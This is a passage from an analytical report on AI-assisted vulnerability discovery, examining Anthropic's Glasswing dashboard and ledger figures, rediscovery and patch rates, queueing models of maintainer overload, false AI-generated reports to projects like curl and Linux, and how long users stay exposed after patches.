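A larger count comes from Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger listed two duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November, out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, thinks other people found and fixed these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. The jump may be less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches.

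The duplicates make up 4.4% of all the findings, well below the rate in *Taking Stock*. But Anthropic had made only 7,349 findings public, and if all the duplicates were among those, the rate would be about 23%. A count of duplicates also doesn't show whether the other finder was an attacker, another defender or a second scan by the same company. So it is too early to conclude that AI has raised the rate of rediscovery, though there are good reasons to expect it.

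More overlap helps defenders only if they fix what they find. In the 100-flaw example, when each side independently finds 50 flaws, a defender who fixes everything they find leaves the attacker with 25. If the two sides use similar models and have 40 flaws in common instead of about 25, the attacker is left with only ten. But if the defender fixes only 12% of the flaws they find, the attacker is left with 47 at the lower overlap and 45 at the higher one. Most of the shared flaws are then still waiting to be fixed, and the attacker already knows about them.

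AI also changes Rescorla's calculation. Rescorla limited the paper's conclusion to the routine publication of familiar types of flaw, and allowed that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. If anyone with a capable model can find a flaw, p_r is close to one and a researcher who keeps quiet only delays its rediscovery. If the average wait for rediscovery falls from four years to six months, then even at a discount rate of 12%, discovery by an attacker has to be only about 6% more harmful than discovery by a researcher for publication to be worthwhile, down from 52%. That makes the case for keeping quiet much weaker, although AI may also increase the damage from publication by helping attackers turn patches into exploits.

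Attackers can try to avoid the overlap, and Chauvin points out that they already do this with fuzzing. Public reports show which parts of open-source programs defenders have fuzzed, and attackers concentrate on the rest. They could do the same with AI by using a different model or searching code that defenders are unlikely to have scanned.

### Can defenders search until little is left?

Chauvin estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos did. Chauvin reasons that nobody had ever searched most of this code for vulnerabilities, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right passage. Chauvin makes exceptions for flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, some memory errors and weaknesses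 in cryptographic protocols.

The figure is a guess, as Chauvin says, and past experience gives reasons to be cautious about it. Rescorla noted that several flaws in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, dated from the original code and had survived audits by its own team. Lohn and Jackson's worry about creative search also applies here, since a new model may find types of flaw that earlier models could not.

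One way to check such an estimate is to compare two searches, much as ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and two independent searches find 60 and 50 of them, with 30 in common. The formula correctly gives a total of 100, and since the searches found 80 different flaws between them, 20 remain. If the searches used similar models, they might still find 60 and 50 flaws but have 45 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 67. Since the searches found 65 different flaws, this would suggest that only about two remain, when there are actually 35.

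When attackers and defenders use the same model, the overlap in what they find helps defenders, but it also makes a search look more complete than it is. Once repeated scans with one model stop finding new flaws, defenders have probably found most of what that model can find. They need a different model, another technique or a skilled person to learn how many flaws remain.

Even if Chauvin is right, a program that started with 100 severe flaws would still have 20 to 30. Removing three-quarters of them makes attacks harder, but an attacker with a 5% chance of finding each of the remaining 25 has a 72% chance of finding at least one.

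### New code, new flaws

Developers keep adding new flaws to working software, although the discussion so far has assumed a fixed number. While the OpenBSD project was removing 87 old flaws, its developers added at least 53 new ones. The true number is probably higher, because people had less time to find flaws in the newer code. Shi and colleagues, who studied a longer record, concluded that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

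Suppose programmers add 50 flaws to a program every year, and at the end of each year defenders find and fix half of all the flaws in it. The number left after each round of fixes settles at 50. If defenders fix 90% each time, it settles at about six. Better searching lowers the number but never brings it to zero.

AI affects how many new flaws are created as well as how they are found. If coding assistants let programmers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, both of those levels double. If the assistants make fewer mistakes than people, the levels rise by less or fall.

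However, Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between how much code a new version of OpenBSD added or changed and how many flaws came with it. The version with the most flaws per million lines, 33 against an average of 6.6, had introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. More people may search security features for flaws, or mistakes in those features may be more likely to count as vulnerabilities. An AI-written game and an AI-written login system of the same length could therefore add very different numbers of usable flaws.

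Chauvin expects the balance to improve most when developers search new code before they release it. In the example, a model that finds 90% of the flaws at that stage cuts the number added each year from 50 to five, and the number left after each clean-up falls in proportion. Developers can also fix these flaws without giving attackers anything to exploit, because no user is running the faulty version.

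## How many of the flaws that AI finds have been fixed?

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 suspected flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, according to the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models find. These were apparently still the latest figures at the end of the month, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated them. The dashboard leaves out flaws that Project Glasswing's partners find in their own products.

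### From suspicion to patch

Anthropic's Claude models have produced 37,966 candidates, which the company's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone has checked them. Six outside security firms check some of the candidates by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009.

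Anthropic had reported 1,862 candidate flaws to maintainers after an outside firm confirmed them, and another 3,225 without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked to see everything. Most of the 5,087 reports therefore did not come from the 6,009 confirmed flaws, and some are probably false alarms.

The table compares the November figures with those in the first version of the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

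| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

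Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if it hasn't told the public, as Coopersmith (2026) pointed out on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. A flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

Most of the drop from 37,966 to 629 happens before any maintainer is involved, so slow responses from maintainers explain only part of it. At least 28,365 candidates, three-quarters of the total, had gone neither to an outside firm nor to a maintainer. Anthropic had also reported fewer than a third of the flaws that the firms confirmed. Some of the others were duplicates or already known, but many were real flaws that Anthropic and the firms had not had the capacity to report. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic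 described itself as "bottlenecked" on the people who validate findings.

### 1.7% or 12.4%

The 629 patches equal 1.7% of the candidates and 12.4% of the reports. The first figure is low partly because nobody has checked most of the models' candidates. The second is a better guide to how well repair is going, because it measures how often a report to a maintainer has led to a fix so far. Dividing by the 6,009 confirmed flaws or the 3,635 acknowledged reports would be misleading, because maintainers may have patched flaws that no firm reviewed, or patched flaws without replying to the report.

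Even 12.4% may understate the share of genuine flaws that maintainers have patched, because the total may include false reports, which they will never patch. If half of the 3,225 unreviewed reports were false, about 3,470 genuine reports would remain, and maintainers would have patched 18% of them.

The share of reports that led to a patch doubled after May, from 6.1% to 12.4%. But over the same period, the number of reports without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and the number that maintainers had not acknowledged rose from 145 to 1,452.

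Maintainers seem to fix the serious flaws first. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%. Claude assigned some of the severity ratings, so the difference between the two rates is approximate. If it holds, the low overall share of flaws patched is less dangerous than it looks.

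The dashboard's figure of 12.4% is close to the repair fraction of 0.12 in the 100-flaw illustration, but the two measure different things. The dashboard counts a patch no matter how late it comes, so its figure rises as maintainers work through old reports, even if attackers used some of those flaws before they were patched.

### Why the patch count lags

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90-day disclosure window. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to rely on Claude to scan the code for the patch. The reports were also adding to the load on people who already had too much to do.

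The first reason is now weaker. Every report made by 22 May was more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, maintainers had fixed only 39% of them by 2 November, and some of the patches must have been for later reports. So well over half of the oldest reports probably had no recorded patch after more than five months. Some of those reports were false or repeated, so fewer real flaws were left unfixed. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirms that some reports of serious flaws had passed their deadline without being published, and gives the maintainers another 30 days.

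In May Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Such an average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so two months after the first reports it would have left out all the slow cases.

It is hard to estimate how many silent fixes the count misses. The dashboard also excludes, by definition, any flaw that the maintainer patched before Anthropic's report arrived. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 such cases among the findings that Anthropic had published by September. Those patches protect users as much as any others do, but they did not result from Anthropic's search.

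### The ledger's 217 fixes

In November VulnCheck, the company that has audited Anthropic's figures most closely, put the number of fixes at 217 and called the result "a staggering failure". The number comes from Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings and is separate from the dashboard's totals.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown:

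- 217 fixed
- 4,866 reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed
- 193 not yet reported
- 1,654 duplicates
- 419 withdrawn

VulnCheck describes all 7,349 findings as "made public", but most entries show little more than a date, a status, a severity rating and a hash, which is a short code computed from the details of the finding. If Anthropic changed the details later, the code would no longer match, so anyone can check a published finding against its entry. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

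*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, treats the 217 as part of the 629. In its account, maintainers have released fixes for 629 findings, and the ledger lists 217 of those as "fixed". Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic's policy was to hold back full technical details for about 45 days after a patch, so a recently patched flaw might not yet be listed that way.

That delay can't explain the whole gap. When Garrity checked in early September, the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 fixes. By 2 November, more than 45 days later, the ledger should have marked nearly all of the 421 as fixed, but it showed only 217. Exceptions to the policy or slow record-keeping could explain the rest. The two counts have differed from the start. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found 27 fixes in the ledger in June, when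 the dashboard already showed 97. In September Garrity also found 70 CVEs in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck itself has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work by searching public records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. A CVE does not prove that a patch exists, and the 442 may include work outside the dashboard, but that many CVEs would be surprising if maintainers had fixed only 217 flaws. Still, outsiders can check only those 217 fixes individually and have to take Anthropic's word for the other 412.

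The trend also depends on which figure is used. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and only 15 fixes. On the dashboard, patches rose by 208 over the same period, or about three a day. By that measure, repair has continued at roughly the same pace as between May and late August.

### What the duplicates are

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. The ledger lists flaws that others already knew about as "withdrawn", along with findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons. VulnCheck took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were rediscovering the flaws, but the number of duplicates doesn't measure that.

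Maintainers may have spent time on duplicate reports. In October, Anthropic said that maintainers who asked for bulk reports had received nearly 5,000 unchecked ones. The November dashboard gives 3,225, and Anthropic explains that the total fell because it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop is close to the number of new duplicates, so most of the duplicates were probably reports that maintainers had already received.

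### Are the findings real, and how serious are they?

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. VulnCheck finds it odd that this rate rose from 90.8% in May while duplicates and withdrawals piled up. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a firm judges it to be a real flaw, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed. The firms give priority to those that look serious, so the other 83% may be less reliable.

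At least part of the rise in the share of reviewed candidates confirmed as valid comes from revised records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, which means they had rejected 432. By November they had reviewed another 1,368, yet the number of rejections had dropped to 367. New reviews can't reduce the number of old rejections, so Anthropic must have changed some verdicts or removed some rejected findings from the count.

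Claude misjudges the severity of flaws more often than it reports flaws that aren't real. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers usually give a rating when they publish an advisory, and they may not publish one for trivial flaws, so the gap could be wider across all findings. Maintainers may also have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms, which have no such reason, disagreed with Claude too. Of 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as genuine but only 1,094 as high or critical.

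The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been less impressed than the outside firms. In May their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described spending hours on five findings that Mythos had labelled as confirmed. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. On 6 November Stenberg wrote that curl had received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the project had published 34 of them. Of those, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. It had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the 25 it had decided on.

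These results don't directly contradict the 94.2% rate. VulnCheck links the later curl reports to OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October, which sends participating projects reports from the models that no person has checked. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The two rates also use different tests. A firm may confirm that a bug is real while the maintainer, who determines whether it gets patched, decides that no attacker could reach it. Curl's results can't establish an error rate for all 680 projects, but they are a reason not to count every one of the 3,225 unreviewed reports as a vulnerability.

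The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that nobody could be sure of that without the data Anthropic hadn't released.

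The ledger addresses part of Schneier's complaint. Its hashes make it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding later, and outsiders can examine individual cases in the published entries. But a hash does not show that a flaw is real, and more than 30,000 candidates had no ledger entry. Despite the criticism, Garrity called the ledger "a meaningful first step" and credited Anthropic with being the first to work publicly enough for others to check.

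Both sides have a commercial interest. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its September audit with an advertisement for its products. KIberblick noted the same of the November audit. That interest may explain VulnCheck's harsh tone, but the ledger figures it quotes are accurate. Anthropic, which sells the models, had not answered *Infosecurity Magazine*'s request for comment when Poireault's article came out.

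### Teams that fix their own code

Flaws seem to get fixed much faster when the people who find them also own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Those 271 fixes are nearly three times the number of patches the dashboard recorded across all 281 open-source projects in May.

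Companies using Anthropic's scanning tool Claude Security, which ran a weaker model than Mythos, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source projects largely to ownership. A company can check a finding, change its own code and release the fix, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer who must first decide whether to believe a stranger's report. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

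None of these figures shows what share of the flaws found were fixed. Mozilla's 271 includes only flaws that it both found and fixed, and neither Anthropic nor its customers have published how many they found but did not fix. A security issue in a company's internal systems may also be much smaller than a vulnerability in a browser. The numbers published for the Glasswing partners are mostly of flaws found. In their first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those categories. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

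Ownership may not be the only thing that affects how many flaws get fixed. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI-assisted search of open-source projects and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. It credits its practice of cross-checking every finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before reporting it. The reports went to 15 projects, an average of eight each, which is close to Anthropic's average of 7.5, so a smaller number of reports per project can't explain the difference in fix rates. Better evidence in each report might explain it, but so might a choice of responsive projects or easily fixed flaws. The publisher also has an interest in its own method looking good.

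### The rise across the industry

The dashboard covers open-source reports from one company, which are too small a share of the flaws disclosed in 2026 to represent the whole industry. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs between January and 9 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. It credits 442 of the 2026 CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. That share understates the effect of Anthropic's models, because a company that uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product may take the credit itself.

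A count of all CVEs includes minor flaws and careless reports, so Epoch AI, a research group, counted only high and critical CVEs reported by 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and the Linux project. In June 2026, these organisations published more than 3.5 times as many as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI attributes some of the increase to better tools but says people may also have been looking harder.

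More CVEs can mean more fixes as well as more danger. Companies usually announce a flaw in their own product when they have a fix ready, and in Lohn and Jackson's older data, about 80% of flaws had a patch on the day of disclosure. If that still holds, the surge in CVEs from large vendors includes thousands of fixes that are not counted on the Glasswing dashboard. Unpatched flaws that AI has found but nobody has announced do not appear in the CVE list.

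## What happens when reports arrive faster than fixes?

Between late May and early November 2026, Anthropic sent open-source maintainers about 21 reports a day and recorded about three patches a day. Many of those reports may be false or minor, but unfinished work still piles up at those rates. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes how waits lengthen as a team nears the most work it can handle.

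### The queue

Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week and reports arrive at random. The mean time from a report's arrival to its fix, in weeks, is:

mean time to a fix = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Reports a week | Mean time to a fix | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 10 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

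The repair takes a tenth of a week on average, and the rest is waiting. Reports come in bunches, and a team can't use a quiet week to fix flaws that nobody has reported yet. A team with little spare capacity therefore takes a long time to catch up after a busy week. But a small drop in the number of reports can also shorten the delay considerably. If a team receiving 9.9 reports a week can turn away one in 11, the mean time from report to fix drops from ten weeks to one.

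The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, that repair times follow a particular random pattern with many short repairs and a few very long ones, and that the team handles one report at a time in order of arrival. It also applies only in the long run. A team that starts with no backlog and receives 9.9 reports a week would take years to reach the ten-week average.

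Contrary to these assumptions, maintainers sometimes receive reports in batches. A team that can fix ten reports a week and normally gets nine needs about 45 weeks to clear 45 extra reports, because it has only one fix a week to spare. If it normally got five a week, it would need nine weeks.

Maintainers also don't have to fix flaws in the order they're reported. Suppose a team can fix 10 flaws a week and receives 12 reports a week, two of them serious. If it drops everything else whenever a serious report arrives, the minor reports don't delay the serious ones, and the mean time to fix a serious flaw is 1/(10 − 2), or an eighth of a week. The backlog of minor flaws grows without limit, but that may do little harm. This works only if the team can tell at once which reports are serious.

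### When overload spoils triage

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company as a network of machines, each with its own repair queue. New code keeps adding to each machine's pool of hidden flaws, and AI multiplies the rate of discovery by a factor k. The backlog stays under control only if, on average in the long run, reports that need action arrive more slowly than they can be fixed. In the short run, a team that gets four such reports a week and can fix ten can cope with a k of up to 2.5.

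Triage gets worse under load in this model. If L is the number of arriving reports divided by the number the team can sort, then whenever L is above 1 the quality of triage is:

Q = 1 / (1 + γ × (L − 1))

γ determines how much damage overload does. If γ is 1 and reports arrive twice as fast as the team can sort them, Q falls to one half and the model doubles the danger from each open flaw, because serious flaws get stuck behind trivial ones. This relationship is an assumption, though Faghani reports that similar formulas led to similar results.

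Attackers get in through unfixed flaws and spread from one machine to the next. As in an epidemic, break-ins keep spreading if each compromised machine leads to more than one other before defenders contain it. Even a small backlog of flaws can be dangerous if it lets attackers spread this way, while a large one may do only local damage if it doesn't.

Faghani simulated 260 machines and compared ways of limiting the damage, including doubling repair capacity and segmentation. Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in at one machine gives less access to the others. In the simulation, it cut the strength of every connection by 60%. The table gives the results for a network with a few heavily connected hubs and flaws discovered at eight times the normal rate. Risk is the compromised share of the network, weighted by importance.

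| Defence | Open flaws per machine | Risk | Largest compromised cluster | Time steps until 20% is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 2.4 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.790 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 0.548 | 2.4 |

On every measure in the table, faster repair alone limits the spread of break-ins on such networks better than segmentation does. According to the abstract and discussion, segmentation can work better, but no other result in the paper supports that claim.

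Faghani's equations suggest why repair did so well. A break-in spreads more easily to a machine with more open flaws, so faster repair reduces spread as well as preventing first break-ins. With the average backlogs in the table, doubling repair makes machines about 57% less susceptible to spread, close to the 60% cut from segmentation. The abstract's claim may be left over from an earlier version, since Faghani mentions rerunning the comparison after changing the model.

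The table doesn't show that companies should choose repair over segmentation, because doubling a repair team may cost far more than dividing a network, and Faghani invented all the inputs. In the simulation, attackers still end up with more than 60% of the network when defenders do both.

### Speeding up both sides

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* models patching as the simple queue above, so the effective patching rate is capacity minus arrivals. While a flaw is open, each attacker using it attracts others, then exploits the flaw and leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at the rate each attracts others minus the rate each leaves.

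The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than both the defender's discovery rate and the effective patching rate. If the growth exceeds the slower of these two rates, increasing the faster one can't make the average finite again.

The paper's example doubles the power of AI for both attackers and defenders. Attackers find flaws and attract other attackers twice as fast, while defenders find flaws twice as fast and have twice the patching capacity. New flaws still appear at the same rate, and attackers still exploit a flaw and leave at the same rate. The last column, calculated from the paper's formula, also doubles those two rates.

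| | Before | AI doubles attack and defence | Every rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flaws | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Patching capacity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Defender's discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth in attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No limit | 34 |

In the middle column, patching improves sixfold and stops being the bottleneck, but attacker growth nearly quadruples and overtakes discovery, which doubles. "No limit" means that the average number of exploits per flaw has no ceiling, because a few flaws stay open for so long and attract so many attackers. In a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite.

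If every rate doubles, the same events happen in half the time and the average stays at 34. If every rate except the arrival of new flaws doubles, the average falls to about seven. The same speedup can therefore hurt defenders, help them or make no difference, depending on which steps AI accelerates. The rates in the example are illustrative, and the growth in attackers would be particularly hard to measure.

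### How much people can handle

Reports to the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rose from two or three a week in about 2024 to around 10 a week over the following year, then to between five and 10 a day in early 2026, according to the developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026). Tarreau blamed the first increase on worthless AI-written reports, but wrote that most of the 2026 reports were correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers to handle them. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to TechSpot (2026).

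The number of fixes has risen too. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) cites a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman in which the number of CVEs fixed per release rises from about 500 to nearly 2,000. So a team's capacity can change, whereas the simple queue treats it as constant. But many of these flaws are minor and in old or obscure drivers, so four times as many CVEs may not mean four times as much work.

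Kernel developers have also reduced the work. In April, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that reporters stop copying the security team into every message. In May, Tarreau drafted guidance on what counts as a security bug, because most reports from automated tools should go through the ordinary bug process. Maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone service. Together, the drivers and ISDN code contained dozens of CVEs. Deleting code also removes its undiscovered flaws.

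By May, the curl project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Daniel Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them, according to his *The pressure* (2026). For each report, someone has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and draft a public advisory. Assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick, so tools that only write patches would leave most of the work to the team.

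Curl's reports also arrive in bunches. About 10 a day came in during one stretch of October, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026), and the 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner arrived in a single email on 5 November. By 18 November the team had judged five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). The change recommended in the wrong report would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. The team had dealt with all but 11 of the real problems in under two weeks, but it had to set other work aside.

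The curl project has tried several ways to manage its workload. It refused all vulnerability reports in July so that maintainers could rest, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Since 26 October it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where volunteers can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use those flaws. The project has also adopted a stricter standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. More than 200 people have contributed code in 2026, a record for the project, but Stenberg now spends more time reviewing their work.

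Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches. Anthropic's two-week average covers only finished patches, so a team could match it even while its backlog grows. Suppose a team receives 20 reports a week and can fix 10. After eight weeks it will have fixed 80 flaws, in an average of two weeks each, but the newest report will wait another eight weeks.

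### The cost of false and trivial reports

A false report uses time that could have gone into a fix. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and each genuine flaw takes four hours to fix, so it can fix 10 a week. With nine genuine reports a week, the mean time to a fix is one week. If three false reports also arrive each week and take an hour each to reject, the mean time rises to about four weeks. A fourth false report each week uses up the last spare hour, and the backlog grows without limit.

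In 2025, the share of vulnerability reports sent to curl that turned out to be real fell from a long-term rate of about 15% to 5%, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026). The team had to read about 20 reports to find one vulnerability, up from about seven. Happe and colleagues point out that a language model can write a plausible false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. The load became so heavy that curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

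Reports of invented bugs have practically disappeared since spring 2026, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). By April the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the remaining reports describe real bugs that no attacker could use. These are harder to dismiss than invented ones, because the maintainer has to understand the bug before deciding it isn't a security problem.

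Checking can cost more than searching, even when the reports are good. In a collaboration with Mozilla, an earlier Claude model produced 112 reports on Firefox, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, which works out to $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. Stenberg's slides include a more extreme example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. A $315 scan of one business application produced 3,560 findings, and triaging them at half an hour each came to about $128,000 in labour, before any fixes. A team could reduce that bill by triaging only the 1,000 findings rated high severity.

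### NIST stops trying to cover everything

The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which many security teams use to decide what to patch first. Its analysts "enrich" CVEs by adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The agency enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. At that pace, it would have covered fewer than half of the 93,450 CVEs that VulnCheck counted by early November 2026.

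On 15 April NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now enriches only those that meet its priority criteria, starting with CVEs in a federal catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, The Record (2026) reports. It moved its backlog of CVEs published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category. NIST admits that the criteria may miss some dangerous flaws, and users can email it to request enrichment of a particular CVE.

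NIST is applying the priority queue described earlier when it chooses which CVEs to add details to first. This protects users if NIST picks the right ones, but a flaw nobody has exploited yet may not get its details until after an attack. NIST's backlog dates from early 2024, so AI discovery can't be its original cause.

### A surge or a permanent overload

A flood of reports may come from a stock of old flaws that will run down, or from new flaws that will keep coming. Faghani's equations allow for both. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, programmers add five a week, and people find 0.5% of the hidden flaws each week, which is also five. A team that can fix 10 a week keeps up easily.

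Then AI makes discovery ten times as fast. In the first week people find about 50 flaws, and the backlog starts to grow. As fewer hidden flaws remain, people find fewer each week. The backlog peaks at about 580 flaws after 44 weeks, and the team clears it after about 180 weeks. From then on, people find five flaws a week, as they did before AI, because nobody can keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them.

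In the long run, the speed of discovery matters less than how many new flaws programmers add. If they added 12 a week, the team would never catch up. The team would also never clear its backlog if better models kept exposing another 900 old flaws more often than every 180 weeks, even though each surge on its own would be temporary.

Tarreau hopes that the surge in kernel bug reports is temporary. In a comment quoted by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*, he suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than developers write them, so a long backlog is shrinking. rgmoore replies that this depends on checking new code just as closely before it goes in. Stenberg also predicts in his slides that the wave will probably slow down eventually, but programs can combine curl's many options in an almost infinite number of ways, and AI tools report odd results from combinations that nobody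 uses. These reports may stop only if maintainers no longer accept them as vulnerabilities.

The date each reported flaw entered the code would be the most useful evidence of whether the overload will last. It should pass if most reports concern old code and those about recent code are well within the team's capacity to fix, but it won't if reports about code from the past year alone exceed that capacity. If repeated scans with the same model found fewer new flaws each time, that would also suggest the overload is temporary.

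Projects would also have to publish how many reports they receive and close each week, how long the open ones have waited, and how many hours each report takes. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that companies reporting AI discoveries publish several of these figures, including the hours maintainers spend on review. Without them, a fall in reports is hard to interpret. Curl received only eight reports in the week to 21 November, none of them a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for that date (2026). That could be the start of a decline, but it is only one week's figure, and the project had changed its reporting rules less than a month earlier.

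## How long do users stay exposed after a fix exists?

A flaw stays open on each machine until somebody installs the patch there. In 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to finish patching a flaw that attackers were already using, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). They fully patched only about a quarter of these flaws.

### Why a patch raises the risk for people who wait

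Attackers can compare a patch with the old code to find the flaw, so anyone who waits to install the patch faces better-informed attackers than before its release. Attackers can also use version numbers to identify machines that still have the flaw.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 0.1% chance of a break-in each day while the flaw is secret, and a 1% chance each day once the patch is public. If the patch were never released, the chance of a break-in over a year would be 31%. Once it is released, an owner who installs it after nine days has a 9% chance, one who takes 43 days has a 35% chance, and one who never installs it has a 97% chance. Owners who take longer than about 36 days would have been safer that year if the patch had never been released.

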